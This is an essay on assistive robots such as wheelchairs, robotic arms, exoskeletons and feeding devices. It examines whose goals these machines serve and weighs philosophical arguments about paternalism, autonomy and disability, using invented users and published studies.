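# Assistive Robots and the User's Own Goals: Goal Inference, Autonomy and Paternalism

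## Assistive robots and the question of whose goal they serve

An assistive robot is a machine, such as a powered wheelchair, exoskeleton or robotic arm, that senses, computes and moves to help a disabled person act. Some carry the person or move their limbs. Others work beside the body, for example by lifting a spoon or opening a cupboard. Robots that help by coaching or keeping someone company belong to a separate field, which *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) calls socially assistive robotics.

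Every assistive robot moves towards a goal, such as reaching a doorway, delivering a mouthful of soup or producing a symmetrical walking pattern. The user may have chosen that goal, or an engineer, a therapist, an insurer or a relative may have chosen it, sometimes years before the user first touched the machine. The goal these people choose is often the one the user wants. When it isn't, the user is badly placed to insist on a different one, because the user depends on the machine to move at all.

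Nanavati and colleagues reviewed 87 user studies and found that most of the research is aimed at people with motor impairments, blind people or older adults. People with motor impairments are the most relevant group for questions of control. This group includes people with spinal cord injuries, cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy, stroke, and ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that drive the muscles.

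### On sale and in the laboratory

Powered wheelchairs were by far the most common of these machines in 2015, according to Argall's *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots*. The user steers an ordinary one entirely with a joystick. Argall's laboratory in Chicago, like many others, added range sensors, a depth camera and a computer to make a "smart" chair that avoids collisions. Other groups have built chairs that pass through doorways or follow a wall. One survey that Argall cites estimated that 1.4 to 2.1 million people would benefit from a smart chair at least some of the time.

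Robotic arms that attach to a wheelchair are much rarer. The Jaco, made by the Canadian company Kinova, is the only such arm on the US market with a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) registration, according to Disability Rights California's *How To Get Medi-Cal To Cover An Assistive Robotic Arm*. Kinova's 2024 recall of Jaco arms over a possible fire hazard covered 949 units worldwide, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0049-2025* (2024). That figure is a rough guide to how many people own one, but it suggests the number is closer to a thousand than to a hundred thousand.

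Cost is part of the reason. In *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia*, Craig (2026) puts the price of an arm at more than $50,000 and describes the case of Devin Hamilton, a mechanical engineer in New York State with cerebral palsy and quadriplegia. Hamilton borrowed a Jaco arm during the pandemic and found that he could cook with a microwave, shave and open pill bottles without an aide. State officials called the arm experimental and refused to pay for it. In November 2026, after more than four years of appeals, a court ruled that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, should cover it. California's Medicaid programme has covered such arms since September 2024. According to Disability Rights California, Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, has no policy on them.

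Exoskeletons, motorised frames that the user wears, are still mostly clinic equipment. Pennic (2026), in *Wandercraft Acquires Ekso Bionics from ChronoScale*, reports that more than 700 rehabilitation centres have one of two models, Atalante X or EksoNR, both of which now belong to the French company Wandercraft. Wandercraft also has two models for the home, Indego Personal and Eve. The FDA cleared Eve in August 2026 for adults with spinal cord injuries who can work its remote control. According to Wandercraft (2026), the clearance covers use only on level surfaces, indoors or on an adjoining patio, with a specially trained companion supervising. Pennic reports that personal exoskeletons have cost $75,000 to $100,000 or more. Kessler Foundation (2026), one of the sites that tested Eve, cites an estimate that 308,620 people in the United States live with traumatic spinal cord injury, but it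 is hard to guess how many of them will ever own an exoskeleton.

Powered prostheses, which replace a missing limb with a motorised one, have long been on sale, but people often give them up. Argall reports published rejection rates from 6% to 100%. This range is too wide to infer much about the typical user, but poor control is a recurring reason for rejection.

Feeding robots are the cheapest of these robots. The Obi3 scoops food from one of four compartments and brings it to the user's mouth. The user presses a switch to choose the compartment and call for each bite. A retailer lists it at $12,950 (eSpecial Needs' *Obi 3 Robotic Feeding Device*). *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) describes a one-week trial in which 15 people with severe impairment of both arms used the robot for at least five meals each, in homes, schools and clinics.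 Their average impairment score for self-feeding fell from 3.80 to 0.60. That is a very large change, and it is plausible that people who could not lift a spoon can get food to their mouths with the robot. But Fairman works for the manufacturer, which devised the scale, and nobody has published a validation of the scale. The trial was also short for a machine that people would use for years.

More assistive robots exist in laboratories. One recent paper, *Tongue-Controlled Hand Exoskeleton Achieves 96% Grasping Success* (Nandi, 2026), describes a soft robotic hand exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, which the wearer controls with the tongue. Laboratory results call for some caution, because half of the studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed had no disabled participants. Some researchers instead put blindfolds or braces on non-disabled volunteers.

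### Two inputs, six directions

Ruth, an invented user, has a high spinal cord injury. She lives alone in her own flat, and aides come in for part of the day. Her powered wheelchair has a robotic arm like the Jaco. She wants a cup from the kitchen counter.

The arm needs six numbers at every moment to put its hand around the cup. Three set the hand's position (left or right, forward or back, up or down) and three set how it tilts, turns and rolls. A wheelchair needs only two, heading and speed. Ruth drives both machines with the chair's joystick, which has two axes, enough for the chair but four too few for the arm.

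The usual remedy is mode switching. The joystick governs two of the arm's directions at a time, and Ruth presses a button to move on to the next two. Six directions make three modes, and opening and closing the fingers makes a fourth. So she slides the hand forward and to the left, switches, lowers it, switches again to level the wrist, finds that the hand now sits a little too far forward, and cycles back to the first mode to correct it. (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, use "mode-switching" for something else, the handing of control back and forth between person and robot.)

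Many people with paralysis cannot use a joystick. A sip-and-puff device, which the user works by sucking and blowing on a straw, generally gives one dimension of control, so the arm needs seven modes instead of four. The signal is also all-or-nothing, so blowing harder does not make the arm go faster. An eye tracker shows where Ruth is looking, but she looks at plenty of things she does not want. Farhadi and colleagues explain that electrical signals from the brain or muscles are noisy, carry little information per second, and vary both between people and within the same person.

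Argall calls it a paradox that the more severe a person's impairment, the harder it often is to operate the machine that is supposed to help. Even with wheelchairs, which move in only two dimensions, more than half of powered wheelchair users had complaints about control, according to a survey of 200 clinicians that Argall cites. For robotic arms, *Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Arm Devices*, an assessment by the American insurer Molina Healthcare, includes the complaint that complex tasks typically take too long. Molina, which has an interest in the answer, blames the arm's limited number of motors, but mode switching would produce the same complaint even if the motors were adequate.

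Designers respond by increasing the robot's autonomy, which is how much it does without human command. Ruth supplies the two numbers she can, and the robot supplies the other four. If the cup stands in front of the kettle, a forward push on the joystick fits both, but each needs a different wrist angle. The robot therefore needs a goal before it can choose its four numbers. In Argall's terms, a robot that shares control with a person needs a notion of that person's goals, and must estimate them if nobody has specified them.

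Users can sometimes tell the robot their goal. In most of the automated wheelchair arms that Argall surveyed, the user selected at least the task or the object, and the robot worked out the motion. Other systems estimate the goal from the user's inputs, which is typical of shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control the same motion together. In still others, the designer fixes the goal in advance, which is easy to overlook when the goal seems obvious. For example, Argall's wheelchair gradually takes over when its projected path meets an obstacle and hands control back as soon as it can. This assumes that the driver doesn't want to touch the obstacle, which is wrong if the obstacle is a swing door that the driver means to push open with the footrest.

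### Four levels of goal

Ruth has goals at several levels at once, so a robot that identifies the right cup has identified only one of them. Her broadest goal is to keep living at home. Her current activity is cooking supper, and her immediate target within that activity is this cup, not the one beside it. She also has a goal for the manner of the movement, which is that the arm should move slowly and come in from the left because there is a hot pan on the right.

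A machine can serve one of these goals and override another. If the arm moves quickly to the correct cup along the shortest path, over the pan, Ruth gets the cup she wanted but not in the way she wanted. If it brings a plastic cup because plastic is easier to grip, supper can go ahead, but with a cup she did not choose. Her care agency could also cut her aides' hours because the arm works so well. Living at home would then become harder for her, even if the arm brought every cup as she wished.

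In a different case, the designer might program the arm not to work near the stove, reasoning that a bad burn could put Ruth in a nursing home. This blocks the activity to serve a life goal that really is hers. It is also paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

Engineers have tended to split the levels between the user and the machine. Argall describes many smart wheelchairs in which the user picks the destination and the machine handles the detailed motion. Farhadi and colleagues likewise make the human the team leader, who sets high-level objectives rather than issuing continuous low-level commands. This division is sensible when inputs are scarce, but it can suggest that the lower levels matter less to the user. Hamilton's experience is evidence that this may be wrong. Before he had the arm, he could go to a restaurant alone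 and eat, but he could not manage the cutlery, so he lowered his face to the plate. Without the Jaco, he told Craig, "I'd have to eat like an animal". He could already achieve the activity and the target. The arm changed the manner in which he ate, and that made him willing to go out and meet people.

### Personal autonomy, independence and robot autonomy

When engineers write "autonomy," they usually mean the robot's, while philosophers usually mean personal autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life by aims they hold as their own. Independence differs from both and means doing something without another person's help.

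Independence, personal autonomy and robot autonomy can easily vary separately. When Ruth tells an aide which recipe to follow, which pan to use and how much salt to add, she depends on someone else's hands but still decides everything about the supper that matters to her. She has personal autonomy without independence. If a robot instead cooks her one approved meal at six every evening, she needs nobody's help and the robot's autonomy is high, but she decides very little. The same amount of robot autonomy could serve her well if she had only to ask for soup in the blue bowl and the robot did the rest. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether a user is in charge from how much the robot does by itself.

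Studies of devices often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. The scale in the Obi3 trial ran from complete dependence to independent performance, so it measured independence. Fairman concludes that the device may also enhance users' autonomy. That could well be right, since users choose each bite, but the scores don't measure autonomy. Eve is the reverse case, because the wearer may walk for reasons entirely their own but cannot walk without a companion present.

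Independence still matters, because people can govern their lives by directing helpers only when helpers are available. Hamilton is approved for 98 hours of assistance a week but sometimes gets 50 to 60, because aides are scarce. Before he had the arm, he sometimes skipped meals when nobody was there.

Which goals are good ones for a robot also depends on how one understands disability. On the medical model, disability is a condition of the person's body, to be cured, treated or compensated for. On the social model, as Nanavati and colleagues describe it, disability results from a mismatch between a person's abilities and their environment. Walking is an obvious aim under the medical model for someone who cannot walk. Under the social model, the stairs and the high shelf are part of the problem, and a wheelchair with a ramp and a lower counter may be all the person needs. Hamilton made some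 changes of this kind when he laid out his kitchen so that he could reach the counters and appliances from his chair. The same robot can fit both models. An exoskeleton looks like a medical-model device, but Wandercraft describes its exoskeleton, Eve, as a complement to the wheelchair, and one of its test pilots talks about reaching the highest kitchen cabinet. A robotic arm can be seen as replacing a missing function or as making an unaltered kitchen usable, though it does the same thing in either case. The choice of model matters when someone has to decide whether the machine has succeeded, since success could mean that the body moved more normally or that the person got what they wanted.

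### The claim and the doubts about it

The central claim is that an assistive robot should serve its user's own goals, at each level where the user has one, and that anyone who would override those goals needs a better reason than believing they know best. This is easy to accept as a general principle but harder to apply to actual robots. A robot that receives a single puff of air as input has to guess what the user wants, and it guesses from a list of possible goals that someone else drew up. It is also unclear how much control people want. Argall reports that users overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little as possible, but a tired person may be glad to choose only the cup and let the robotic arm work out how to pick it up.

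Other doubts concern the goals themselves. Ruth may want something dangerous to her or to a visitor, or may be unable to understand the risk on a particular day. Her aides and the insurer that paid for the arm also have their own goals, some of them legitimate. Perhaps the most awkward doubt is that someone who has had few options for years may have learned to ask for little. A robot that faithfully does what she asks might then be serving goals shaped by that lack of options.

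## What is wrong with imposing a goal on someone for their own good

A designer who programs Ruth's robotic arm to stay away from the stove may well save her from a bad burn. Philosophers were arguing about such rules long before robotic arms existed, mostly in discussions of seat belts, motorcycle helmets and doctors. Their arguments apply fairly well to robots, though some prove less than they seem to.

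### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, if:

- this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented; and
- the first party does it only because they believe it will be good for the other person.

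The stove rule meets all three conditions if the designer made it for Ruth's sake and never asked her. Ruth need not object, or even know the rule exists. She may find that the arm stops short of the hob and assume it is faulty.

The word "only" excludes rules that protect other people. If the arm slows down near a visitor's face, the rule protects someone other than Ruth, and John Stuart Mill's harm principle permits it. Mill argues in *Individual Freedom*, an extract from *On Liberty* (1859), that society may compel people only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing them, though it is a good reason to argue or plead with them. Mill meant this to apply to adults, not children.

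Paternalism can also take the form of a rule that restricts one group to protect another group that would willingly take the risk, which Dworkin calls impure paternalism. The FDA's clearance of the Eve exoskeleton is arguably an example, because it limits the use for which Wandercraft can market the device, and the people it protects include wearers who might be willing to cross their own kitchen without a trained companion.

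### Uninformed choices and mistaken aims

In Mill's best-known example, a person is about to step onto a damaged bridge and does not understand the language in which others are shouting warnings. A soft paternalist would hold the person back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, then let them cross if they still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop them anyway. The term "soft paternalism" comes from Joel Feinberg, who counted ignorance, coercion and derangement among the factors that can make a choice less than voluntary. On this view, others may step in to supply information or point out a lapse in reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes.

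If Ruth's robotic arm pauses beside a pan, tells her that it is hot, and carries on when she confirms, that is soft paternalism at most. Refusing to move would be hard paternalism. Most of the caution a robot needs could probably take the soft form, but even this burdens someone who uses a sip-and-puff device, because each confirmation takes another puff and twenty of them could spoil a meal.

Another distinction is whether the person is supposedly mistaken about means or ends. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that would defeat the person's own ends, for example by making people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist also interferes with the ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really do prefer the wind in their hair to being safer.

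This line is hard to draw with assistive robots, because a means at one level can be an end at another. An engineer may see the path of a spoon as a means to eating, and so something to optimise, but for Devin Hamilton the manner of eating was an aim in itself. Someone who changes how a user moves may believe they are improving the means when they are overriding one of the user's aims.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why it is worse to interfere with a person's ends by dividing rational agency into three powers: recognising options as worth considering, choosing among them, and carrying out the choice. Cholbi imagines a parent who fears that an adult child will drink too much. The parent could keep the child ignorant of alcohol or exaggerate its dangers. If the child had already decided not to drink, the parent could hide an invitation to a bar. All three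 are deceptions, but Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation needs the least justification because it leaves the child's own aim in place. By the same reasoning, if a patient has chosen to practise walking, a clinic that moves the wheelchair out of reach does something less bad than a clinic that never tells a patient how much faster a wheelchair would be than an exoskeleton.

This ranking doesn't fully fit robots. An arm that won't go near the stove blocks Ruth's attempt to cook but doesn't change her wish to. Cholbi ranks this as the mildest kind of interference, but it isn't mild for someone who has no other way to reach the stove. Cholbi partly allows for this, since physical restraint can be a serious wrong apart from the paternalism.

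Some interference removes no options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call it a nudge when someone arranges choices so that people tend to pick what is good for them by their own judgment, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. By definition, a nudge forbids nothing and does not significantly change the money or effort each option takes. A feeding robot that lists vegetables first might qualify if the user can tap any item on a screen. If the user has to puff into a switch to move through the list one item at a time, the same menu makes dessert harder to choose than vegetables.

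### The argument from knowledge

The simplest argument for serving the user's own goals runs as follows.

1. An assistive robot should do what is best for its user.
2. Users usually know better than anyone else what is best for them.
3. So the robot should usually serve the goals that the user has chosen.

Mill supplied most of the support for the second premise, in passages collected in Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism* (1971). Mill argued that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than others do, and have the most at stake. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. When the public interferes in someone's private life, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place."

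Mill's critics replied that nobody had shown this. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people reason so badly that their choices often undercut their own goals, and that governments should therefore sometimes stop them. Dworkin's middle position seems right. An argument about who usually knows best can establish only a presumption in favour of the person's choice, not an absolute rule against overruling it.

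The presumption is probably stronger for assistive robots than for seat belts. Users have evidence that nobody else has about whether a strap hurts or a tremor gets worse in the evening. The people who would overrule them also tend to be biased. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) points out that ableism distorts non-disabled people's views of what disabled people need, what they can do for themselves, and how much good non-disabled people's help does. Conly's evidence about human reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because it applies to designers and clinicians as much as to users.

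Still, users are not the best judges of everything. A pressure sensor in a seat can detect that skin is starting to break down when the person sitting there has no feeling below the waist. The presumption that users know best is much stronger for their feelings, tastes and priorities than for facts that an instrument can measure.

### The argument from self-government

Dworkin finds a different argument in Mill, one that does not depend on people choosing well.

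1. Governing one's own life is valuable in itself, however good or bad the choices.
2. Imposing a goal on someone takes away some of that self-government, even if the goal is a better one.
3. So there is a reason not to impose a goal even on someone who has chosen badly.

Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. Dworkin thinks this explains why Mill's ban on paternalism is absolute, even though Mill's utilitarian reasoning could support only a presumption against it.

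Philosophers disagree about how much weight the reason in the conclusion carries. Many Kantians think it is decisive, because overriding an adult for their own good treats them as a mere means to that good. Others weigh self-government against the harm that a bad choice would do. A further difficulty is that restricting someone now may protect their self-government later. Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery. The designer of the stove rule could similarly say that a nursing home would take far more control away from Ruth than a small no-go zone in her kitchen. The argument is reasonable when the danger is large and likely and the restriction is small. But people can defend almost any restriction on a disabled person as protecting that person's future freedom, so anyone who uses the argument ought to say how likely the danger is.

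Dworkin goes further and argues that rational people, knowing they are sometimes ignorant or weak-willed, would agree in advance to some limited protection from their own mistakes, much as they might take out insurance. He was writing mainly about laws, and legislators cannot ask each citizen about each measure, but a robot's designer or installer can usually ask the one person concerned. Ruth might want the no-go zone only late at night, when she is tired. She would then resemble Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Dworkin thinks the crew are fairly well justified in obeying the earlier order. But if Ruth has said no, it is hard to see why it should matter what a fully rational version of her would have agreed to.

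The second premise also needs a limit, because not every decision a robot makes takes self-government away from its user. If Ruth is happy to let the arm set the angle of each joint, she has not given up any decision she wanted to make herself.

### The argument from respect

Philosophers who have written about paternalism more recently put less stress on lost liberty and more on insult.

1. Someone who overrides a person for that person's own good substitutes their own judgement on a matter that is the person's to decide.
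2. This treats the person as inferior or childlike.
3. It is wrong to treat a competent adult in this way, even if they benefit.
4. So it is wrong to override competent adults for their own good, even if they benefit.

Seana Shiffrin developed the idea behind the first two premises. Shiffrin identifies paternalism by its motive, which is distrust of the other person's judgement together with confidence that one's own is better. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, retells Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because they think the friend asks for help too often and would gain confidence by building it alone. The refusal seems paternalistic even though it does not restrict the friend's liberty. An exoskeleton could similarly be set up to hold back its assistance so that the wearer works harder. A wearer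 who came for exercise wants this, but one who is trying to get to the bathroom does not.

Barclay also uses a distinction from Daniel Groll that fits robots well. Bob, whose competence nobody doubts, refuses a feeding tube. The surgeon weighs the risk that he will die against the distress the operation would cause him, then tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want it. Bob gets his way but has good reason to be annoyed, since the decision was never hers to make. In Groll's terms, the surgeon treated Bob's will as *substantively decisive*, meaning that it carried the most weight in her calculation of what was good for him. She should have treated it as *structurally decisive*, meaning as an order that excludes his own good from her calculation.

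An engineer could make the surgeon's mistake by writing a formula for the user's welfare that gives the user's command a very large weight. The robot would obey except on the rare occasions when the other terms together outweighed the command, and the user would probably have no way of predicting those occasions.

Barclay's own thesis goes against the argument from respect, or at least a common use of it. Many disability advocates want to replace surrogate decision-making, in which a guardian decides, with supported decision-making, in which the person gets help to make and express their own decision. Barclay argues that a surrogate sometimes shows more respect. One of her examples is Rose, a fifty-year-old woman she knew who had a severe cognitive disability and developed lymphoma. Rose was terrified of doctors and believed that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she left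 the house. The people around her explained the illness and the treatment at length, then took her refusal as final, and she died. Barclay objects that they left Rose's welfare out of the deliberation. Because people with cognitive disabilities so often suffer medical neglect, this omission can suggest that Rose's life mattered less than other people's. Barclay does not say that they should have forced chemotherapy on her, and a surrogate might also have decided against it because of the terror it would have caused.

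This is a good objection to the idea that not intervening is always respectful, since indifference can also be insulting. But the example is narrow, because Rose's life was at stake and she misunderstood her situation so badly that explanation didn't help. Ruth understands what a hot pan does. Barclay's argument doesn't support overruling her, and the law has its own tests of decision-making capacity for people whose understanding is in doubt.

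Barclay's article also bears on robots that guess what their users want. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis had proposed that a trustee could do some or all of the reasoning for a person with a profound cognitive disability, much as a prosthetic arm does some of the work of a missing one. Barclay replies that a runner chooses to put on a prosthetic leg, whereas it is often unclear how a person with a profound cognitive disability could accept or reject a trustee. She adds that claiming such complete access to another person's mind is disrespectful. Her example is Ken, who answers for his partner at every appointment. Ken would be disrespectful even if his answers were usually right, because he assumes he can see nearly everything in her mind. A robot that acted on its estimate of Ruth's wishes and gave her no way to contradict it would put her in the same position as Ken's partner.

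### If the robot really did know better

In Liedo (2024), *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, a home-care robot has good grounds for concluding that an older woman should stop salting her food. Liedo lists several reasons why she might continue: she might forget, play down her illness because she feels well, or simply decide not to look after herself in this way. The robot can use what it knows to remind her if she has forgotten, or to show her the readings if she has underestimated her illness. But if she has decided to keep salting her food, medical data can't settle how much the taste of dinner matters compared with a somewhat higher risk.

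The case is harder if the robot also correctly predicts that she will regret her choice. The argument from knowledge then fails because its second premise is false in her case. The argument from self-government is no weaker, because it does not depend on her choosing well.

The argument from respect survives in a weaker form, since the woman can no longer complain that the claim to superior judgement is false. Cholbi replies that respect means honouring the boundaries between agents, and that it involves supposing that other people's ends rest on adequate reasons. This reply is rather weak if there is proof that the reasons are inadequate. Groll's point about authority is stronger. A chess master who watches a friend play may see a much better move, but that does not entitle the master to reach over and make it. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, similarly treats opposition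 to paternalism as a filter that stops certain facts from counting as reasons when they otherwise would. On such a view, the benefit to the woman can be real and still not count in favour of taking the salt away.

Mill permits persuasion, so a robot may tell her that a choice is bad for her. But Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that people can fail to respect someone even while giving them good reasons, for example by giving them too many or by rushing them. A warning about salt at every meal might be disrespectful in this way, especially if it comes from the robot that is feeding her.

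Neither of the surviving arguments rules out paternalism in every case. Cholbi thinks that an act's being paternalistic is a powerful objection to it, but one that a large enough benefit could outweigh. This seems more plausible than the strict Kantian view. Even so, knowing better than someone what is good for them justifies overriding them much less than it first appears to.

### Whose aims are a person's own?

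The argument from self-government leaves open what makes an aim someone's own. In work that began in the early 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked for an answer in the person's attitude to their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully the smoker's own if the smoker wants to be moved by it. Dworkin similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and either accept them or try to change them.

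This gives a robot some reason to look beyond the latest input. Suppose Ruth has told the arm not to fetch cigarettes, but later steers it towards the packet. If she still stands by her earlier instruction, it reflects her aim better than her joystick input does. But only Ruth can say whether she does. A relative or designer who claims to speak for her "real" wishes is again imposing a goal on her.

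Relational accounts of autonomy, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in a 2000 book, start from the fact that people form their aims among other people. Liedo's relational account describes autonomy as a set of capacities that a person's relationships and surroundings can build up or hold back. *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model*, an article about end-of-life care, similarly denies that respecting autonomy is only a matter of leaving people alone.

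The two accounts can give different answers. Suppose Ruth wants to learn to walk in an exoskeleton and, on reflection, endorses that want. Frankfurt would probably be satisfied. A relational theorist would also ask what would happen if she said no, for instance whether her family would be disappointed in her, and whether she has ever met anyone who gave up walking practice and was glad of it. These are good questions, because the same pressures that shape a wish can shape a person's reflection on it. (Adaptive preferences, which people form because they have had few options, are the hardest case.)

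However, relational accounts also give outsiders more grounds for declaring that a choice was not autonomous. Liedo prefers a partly objective notion of well-being, understood as wider possibilities for pleasure and health, and holds that some interferences with a person's will do not override their autonomy. Someone could use these two claims to justify a great deal of interference, but Liedo insists that the robot should never overrule a competent older user. It seems safest to use the relational account to decide what information, support and alternatives to offer, and to have the robot serve the goal the person endorses.

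Neither account requires anyone to do things alone. As Barclay reports, the disability scholars Silvers and Francis object that liberal political theory expects individuals to work out their idea of a good life by themselves, which excludes people who need a lot of help to form or express one. They argue that everyone does this with other people's help, and that the difference is one of degree. Ghosh and colleagues draw on disabled writers who describe care as mutual support, unlike the older view of an expert serving a passive patient.

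Equating autonomy with self-sufficiency also causes practical problems. Anyone who needed an aide would already have lost their autonomy, and others would have little of it left to respect. Replacing the aide with a robot would count as a gain in autonomy, whatever the person thought of the change. The UN disability convention avoids this mistake by listing individual autonomy and the independence of persons separately in its first principle, which *Human rights principles in developing and updating policies and laws* quotes.

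### Can a machine be paternalistic?

Shiffrin holds that a paternalist distrusts another person's judgement, and Dworkin that a paternalist acts from a belief about another person's good. A wheelchair controller probably has neither attitude. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho sets attitudes aside and calls a robot paternalist if, acting without human direction, it does what would be paternalist in a human. Ho then argues that robot paternalism is harder to justify than human paternalism. People expect goodwill from one another and can resent, apologise and forgive, which Ho thinks gives them an extra reason to help that a robot lacks. If Jane falls on the stairs and waves a stranger away, the stranger's concern for her may still justify helping her. A robot feels no concern, and resenting it would be pointless, so Ho concludes that Jane should resent the people who designed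 or deployed it.

Ho is right about where the resentment belongs, but the claim about goodwill is less convincing. Ho concedes that it would be less appropriate to lift Jane right after she has said no. Yet many disabled people would object to the idea that a stranger's concern counts in favour of help they have refused. Ghosh and colleagues list unwanted help as one form of *ableist paternalism*, which they define as paternalism whose only justification is the person's disability. If a kind stranger starts pushing a wheelchair user without asking, the kindness may only make it harder for the wheelchair user to object.

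Liedo relies partly on Ho's argument to conclude that home-care robots should not act paternalistically without human supervision, and that people should handle any conflict between a user's wishes and well-being. That conclusion doesn't really need Ho's premise, because it is enough that a person can answer for the decision afterwards.

Ghosh, Liedo and colleagues define *robot-mediated paternalism* as a robot's involvement in an action that someone intends to benefit the user, when the user does not know the objective or does not want it. They call it "robot-mediated" because a human-led design process produced the robot's behaviour, and any judgement of that behaviour should take the process into account. They also propose analysing social structures, design processes and interactions separately. The definition covers both the overall aim and how the robot pursues it. The poster version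 gives the example of a robot meant to promote healthy eating, which might nudge the user towards healthy recipes or physically take unhealthy food away.

### María's monitoring robot

Their main example is María, an older woman who has trouble with her memory, vision and balance after a recent stroke. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, worries about a second stroke. He offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself.

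Ghosh and colleagues find two possible wrongs here. The robot's mere presence in the house is paternalistic if Matthew imposes it, and so is an alert it then sends him without María's consent. The distinction is useful because people can consent to one and not the other. María might come to like a robot that calls an ambulance when she falls, but still not want her son to know each time she gets up at night.

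They recommend that Matthew and María decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two cannot agree. The argument from respect suggests a firmer answer. If María can understand the risk, the decision is hers, and sharing it gives Matthew a say he would hardly expect if his mother were in good health. He may know the statistics on second strokes better than she does, and he can press them on her, but her refusal should settle the matter. Her trouble with memory could change this only if it prevents her from understanding this particular decision.

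The definition may be too broad, because it covers any objective the user does not know about. Many powered wheelchairs could filter out a driver's hand tremor without the driver knowing. The filter is there for the driver's benefit, so the definition counts it as paternalistic, even though it does not hinder anything the driver is trying to do. Adding Dworkin's first condition, that there must be some interference with liberty or autonomy, would exclude the filter, but it would also exclude Shiffrin's bookcase. It might be better to count only objectives that the user would want a say in.

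In another respect the definition is rightly narrow, since it covers only impositions meant to benefit the user. Suppose a care agency sets Ruth's feeding robot to deliver a bite every ten seconds so that her aide can leave by half past six. Ruth doesn't want this, but nobody intends it to benefit her, so it is not robot-mediated paternalism. The agency is putting its budget or its staff's time ahead of her supper. That may be worse than paternalism, since it doesn't aim at her good, but it may also be easier to defend, because aides are entitled to go home and money spent on one client is not available for another. The relevant questions are whether the arrangement is fair and whether the agency has been honest with her about it, and evidence that faster meals do her no harm would not answer either.

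In practice the motives mix. Matthew may want the alerts partly so that he can sleep. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law on the grounds that injured riders might end up living at public expense, although legislators may well have passed such laws to protect the riders themselves. An insurer could similarly defend the stove rule by citing the cost of treating burns. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the agency would keep the ten-second setting if slow meals were cheaper. If it would switch, it should stop telling Ruth that the setting is for her own good.

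## How other people's goals are built in before the user arrives

A care agency that speeds up Ruth's feeding robot knows who she is, but most of the people who decide what an assistive robot is for never meet its user. Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for ableist paternalism in three places: the structural factors that give some people more money, power and knowledge than others; the design process, from the first idea to the robot's withdrawal from use; and the interaction between the robot and its user. Each affects the others, so a funder's decision may lead to a robot that frustrates its user at breakfast ten years later.

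Walking exoskeletons are a good test case because their goal seems too obvious to question. Many people who cannot walk want to, but funders, engineers, clinicians and insurers have often chosen this goal before anyone asks the person who will wear the exoskeleton.

### The funder's question

The Institute of Medicine's *Spinal Cord Injury* (2005) began when New York State, which funds research on these injuries, asked for advice on speeding up the development of cures. The state's research board asked the Institute's committee to concentrate on reducing paralysis and restoring lost function, and to leave aside rehabilitation that only maintains the function a person still has.

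The committee consulted people with spinal cord injuries and decided that the public's idea of a cure, which is mostly walking, was too narrow, so it broadened the definition to include bladder, bowel and sexual function, pain, pressure sores and depression. It also quoted John Bollinger of Paralyzed Veterans of America, who said that walking again was "not my 'gold standard'" and that the everyday problems were things like pressure sores and dexterity. But the committee could not easily have replied that better wheelchairs or more hours of help would do more good, because New York had not asked about those.

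Governments also see care robots as a way to contain the healthcare costs of an ageing society, writes Carnevale (2015) in *Robots, Disability, and Good Human Life*. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, connect this hope with the success of robots in industry, and recommend that policymakers stop judging the need for healthcare robots by efficiency and productivity alone. Saving money is a legitimate aim for a public funder, but it favours robots that replace an hour of an aide's time over robots that let someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. The hope of saving money probably explains little of the interest in personal exoskeletons, which are expensive and currently take up a second person's time.

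### What people with spinal cord injury rank first

Anderson's 2004 survey, with 681 respondents, is the best known on what people with spinal cord injuries want back. *The health and life priorities of individuals with spinal cord injury* (Simpson, Eng and colleagues, 2012) reports that among people with paraplegia, who have lost the use of their legs but not their arms, 45% ranked sexual function first or second and 38% ranked walking that high. Among people with tetraplegia, whose injury also affects the arms, the use of arms and hands came first, and 40% ranked bladder and bowel control first or second.

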